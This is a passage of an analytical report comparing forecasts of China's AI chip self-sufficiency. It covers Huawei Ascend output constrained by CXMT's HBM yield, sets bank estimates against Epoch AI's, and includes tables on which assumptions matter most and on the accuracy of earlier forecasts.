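The last column is more realistic because Nvidia's output is unlikely to stay flat for two years. All these percentages fall by two-thirds if the 980 has no more computing power per gigabyte than the 960.

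### Why the banks are more optimistic

Several banks and Chinese publications expect China to supply most or all of its own AI chips within two years. Most of them measure self-sufficiency as a share of sales, which can be high even if buyers get much less computing power than they want.

The most optimistic forecast comes from the investment firm Bernstein. According to gotodistance's forum post *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Bernstein expects Chinese companies to be able to supply $19 billion of AI chips in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028. Chinese demand in 2028 would be $88 billion, giving a self-sufficiency rate of 104%. Chinese makers would sell $82 billion of chips at home and could export the rest. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports the same forecast.

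The $91 billion that Bernstein forecasts would buy 4.6 million 950DTs, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. At the September 2026 price of more than $37,000, it would buy at most 1.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. Bernstein's forecast therefore doesn't have to mean vastly more output than Epoch AI's, although newer Chinese chips should give more computing power per dollar by 2028.

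The demand figure matters more. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing from Nvidia's B300 as from the 950DT, and at the September price it buys 6.3 times as much. So $91 billion of 950DTs would provide as much 4-bit computing as $27 billion or $14 billion of B300s. Measured by computing power, the 104% falls to 31% or 16%. The gap is smaller for bandwidth. The two chips offer the same amount per dollar at Epoch AI's prices, and the B300 offers nearly twice as much at the September price.

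In an earlier report, carried by the Chinese research site 发现报告, Bernstein identified a different shortage, with foundry capacity and advanced packaging as the probable main bottlenecks in 2025. It projected that Chinese makers' share of the market would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027, thanks to better chips and rapid growth in 7-nanometre capacity. A forecast based on SMIC's expansion will be higher than one based on CXMT's HBM yield.

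Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast of Chinese demand for AI chips in 2030. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites the bank's earlier forecast of a $67 billion market, with 86% of the chips from Chinese companies. By mid-2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *大摩重磅报告* (2026), the bank expected a $91 billion market and about 70% self-sufficiency. If both percentages refer to value, its forecast of Chinese suppliers' sales rose only from $58 billion to $64 billion, and the self-sufficiency rate fell because expected demand grew faster.

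The bank also thinks Chinese foundry capacity and chip supply will meet "core sovereignty needs" around 2028, according to gmt8press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*. Meeting those needs sounds easier than supplying everything Chinese companies would like to buy.

Chinese coverage mixes several measures. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026) says Chinese makers had about 64% of the market in the first half of 2026. It also forecasts a self-sufficiency rate of just over 40% for the year, rising to around 70% in 2027–28. The 64% is IDC's count of units, so the self-sufficiency rate must measure something else, possibly value. In a third series in the same article, Chinese companies supply only 31% of general-purpose GPUs in 2029. That series probably leaves out Huawei's Ascends, which the industry classifies as a different type of processor.

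TrendForce predicts that Chinese accelerators will take 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also says that access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging is still severely constrained and that the gap between demand and supply is widening. If Beijing and Washington keep Nvidia out, Chinese makers could have 90% of sales and still fall far short of demand.

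The consulting firm Futurum expects China to catch up quickly technologically. Its *Escape Velocity* forecasts that CXMT's HBM production will grow 20.6-fold in eleven quarters, close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of a twentyfold increase in wafers over three years. The two differ more on quality. Futurum treats CXMT as one product cycle behind SK Hynix, with the next generation, HBM4, on CXMT's roadmap for 2027. That schedule looks ambitious because CXMT's first HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3. Even Futurum thinks HBM, rather than processor dies, limits Huawei's output.

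McGuire is more pessimistic than the banks, even with generous assumptions about Huawei. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but these provide only 4% and then 2% of the computing power Nvidia produces. The 4 million chips would equal about 2 million H100s, twice what Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support in 2028. Huawei's share is still low because the implied output for Nvidia is so high. The 2% figure implies that Nvidia will make roughly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2027, a level that Epoch AI doesn't expect until 2028.

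*China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a slower forecast, that China will be 66% self-sufficient in chips made on advanced processes by 2035. The forecast covers phone processors and other such chips as well as accelerators.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei originally planned to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, but AsiaOne reported that the first version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027, but they were comparing it with the Ascend 950. The 960 is supposed to be twice as fast as the 950, so Nvidia's chip would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's.

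Launching the 960 earlier does less for total output, because it has a third less computing power per gigabyte than the 96 GB version of the 950DT. In the middle case for 2027, Huawei gets enough Chinese HBM for 890,000 of those 950DTs, equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. The same memory would make only 297,000 of the 960s, equivalent to 300,000 H100s, though they would be better chips for training large models.

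Huawei seems to plan on foreign memory for most of its 960DTs, so at first these chips may not use much Chinese memory. But their number would then depend on how much Korean HBM Huawei's customers can find. The 960PR could add more supply if it uses cheap memory like the 950PR's. Epoch AI's 2028 forecast leaves out chips of this kind.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in Epoch AI's 2028 forecast. It assumes that SMIC can supply the processor dies.

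| Change | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1% |
| CXMT makes half as many HBM wafers | 500,000 | 0.5% |
| HBM yield is 25% instead of about 41% | 600,000 | 0.6% |
| HBM yield is 70% | 1.7 million | 1.7% |
| Huawei halves the memory on each 960 | 2 million | 2% |
| Huawei also makes 750,000 chips without HBM, each as fast as a 960 | 1.8 million | 1.8% |
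| Huawei smuggles as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers | 2 million | 2% |

Chip design matters about as much as yield, although chips with half the memory would be good at fewer things.

If CXMT reached a 70% yield and Huawei both halved the memory per chip and made the 750,000 chips without HBM, Huawei's output would be about 4.2 million H100-equivalents. That would be 17–21% of what an unrestricted China might buy from Nvidia in 2028. Making that many would take about 34,000 SMIC wafers a month, which is reasonable if Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC's capacity but impossible if China is still making fewer than 20,000 a month.

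Nvidia's output is uncertain too. Epoch AI thinks the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, could be anywhere from as fast as the current Rubin to twice as fast, with a central estimate near the bottom of that range. If it were twice as fast, Nvidia's output would nearly double and Huawei's share would fall by almost half, even if Huawei's own output stayed the same.

### How earlier forecasts have done

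Forecasts only a year or two ahead have often been wrong by a factor of two or more.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, July 2024 | Huawei sells 550,000 910Bs in 2024 | 507,000 Ascends of all kinds, by the firm's later estimate |
| Reported Huawei target for 2025 | 400,000 Ascends | 812,000, according to IDC |
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | 812,000 |
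| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | 812,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 Ascends in 2025, or 800,000 in the aggressive case | 812,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Under 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | 572,000 in the first half |
| Financial Times, August 2025 | China aims to triple AI chip output in 2026 | Shipments in the first half ran about 56% above the 2025 rate |
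| J.P. Morgan, 2025 | SMIC makes 300,000–350,000 large chips for Cambricon in 2026 | Cambricon shipped about 100,000 accelerators in the first half |
| Bernstein, early 2026 | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falls to 8% in 2026 | 34% in the first half, according to IDC |

The 550,000 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*, and the 400,000 target comes from Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) summarises the Financial Times report, and 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives J.P. Morgan's numbers. Bernstein may have measured Nvidia's share by value, which would explain some of the error in its estimate.

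Most forecasts for Huawei in 2025 were too low. Patel and colleagues came much closer, probably because they counted the TSMC dies and Korean HBM that Huawei already had. Their 2026 forecast was too low, partly because they didn't expect Huawei to plan so many chips without HBM. Forecasts for the rest of the industry have more often been too high, especially when they relied on government targets or planned factory capacity.

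J.P. Morgan's 2025 forecast for Cambricon looks too low, and its next one looks too high. The bank expected SMIC to make only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips for Cambricon in 2025, but Cambricon shipped 116,000 accelerators. Some of those may have been small cards or contained dies from elsewhere. Cambricon would have to ship at least 200,000 accelerators in the second half of 2026 to reach the bank's next forecast.

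Huawei's own plans haven't been reliable either. In September 2025 it was aiming for about 100,000 950DTs, according to *invezz news on Huawei*, a forum post by DanX that relays press reports. Epoch AI forecasts 320,000 for 2026, even though the chip reached its first customer cluster only in mid-November.

Hidden stockpiles of foreign components should cause smaller forecasting errors by 2030, since Huawei will have used up what it bought before the export controls. Forecasters will still have to guess how quickly CXMT's yield improves and how much memory Huawei will put on a chip it hasn't described yet.
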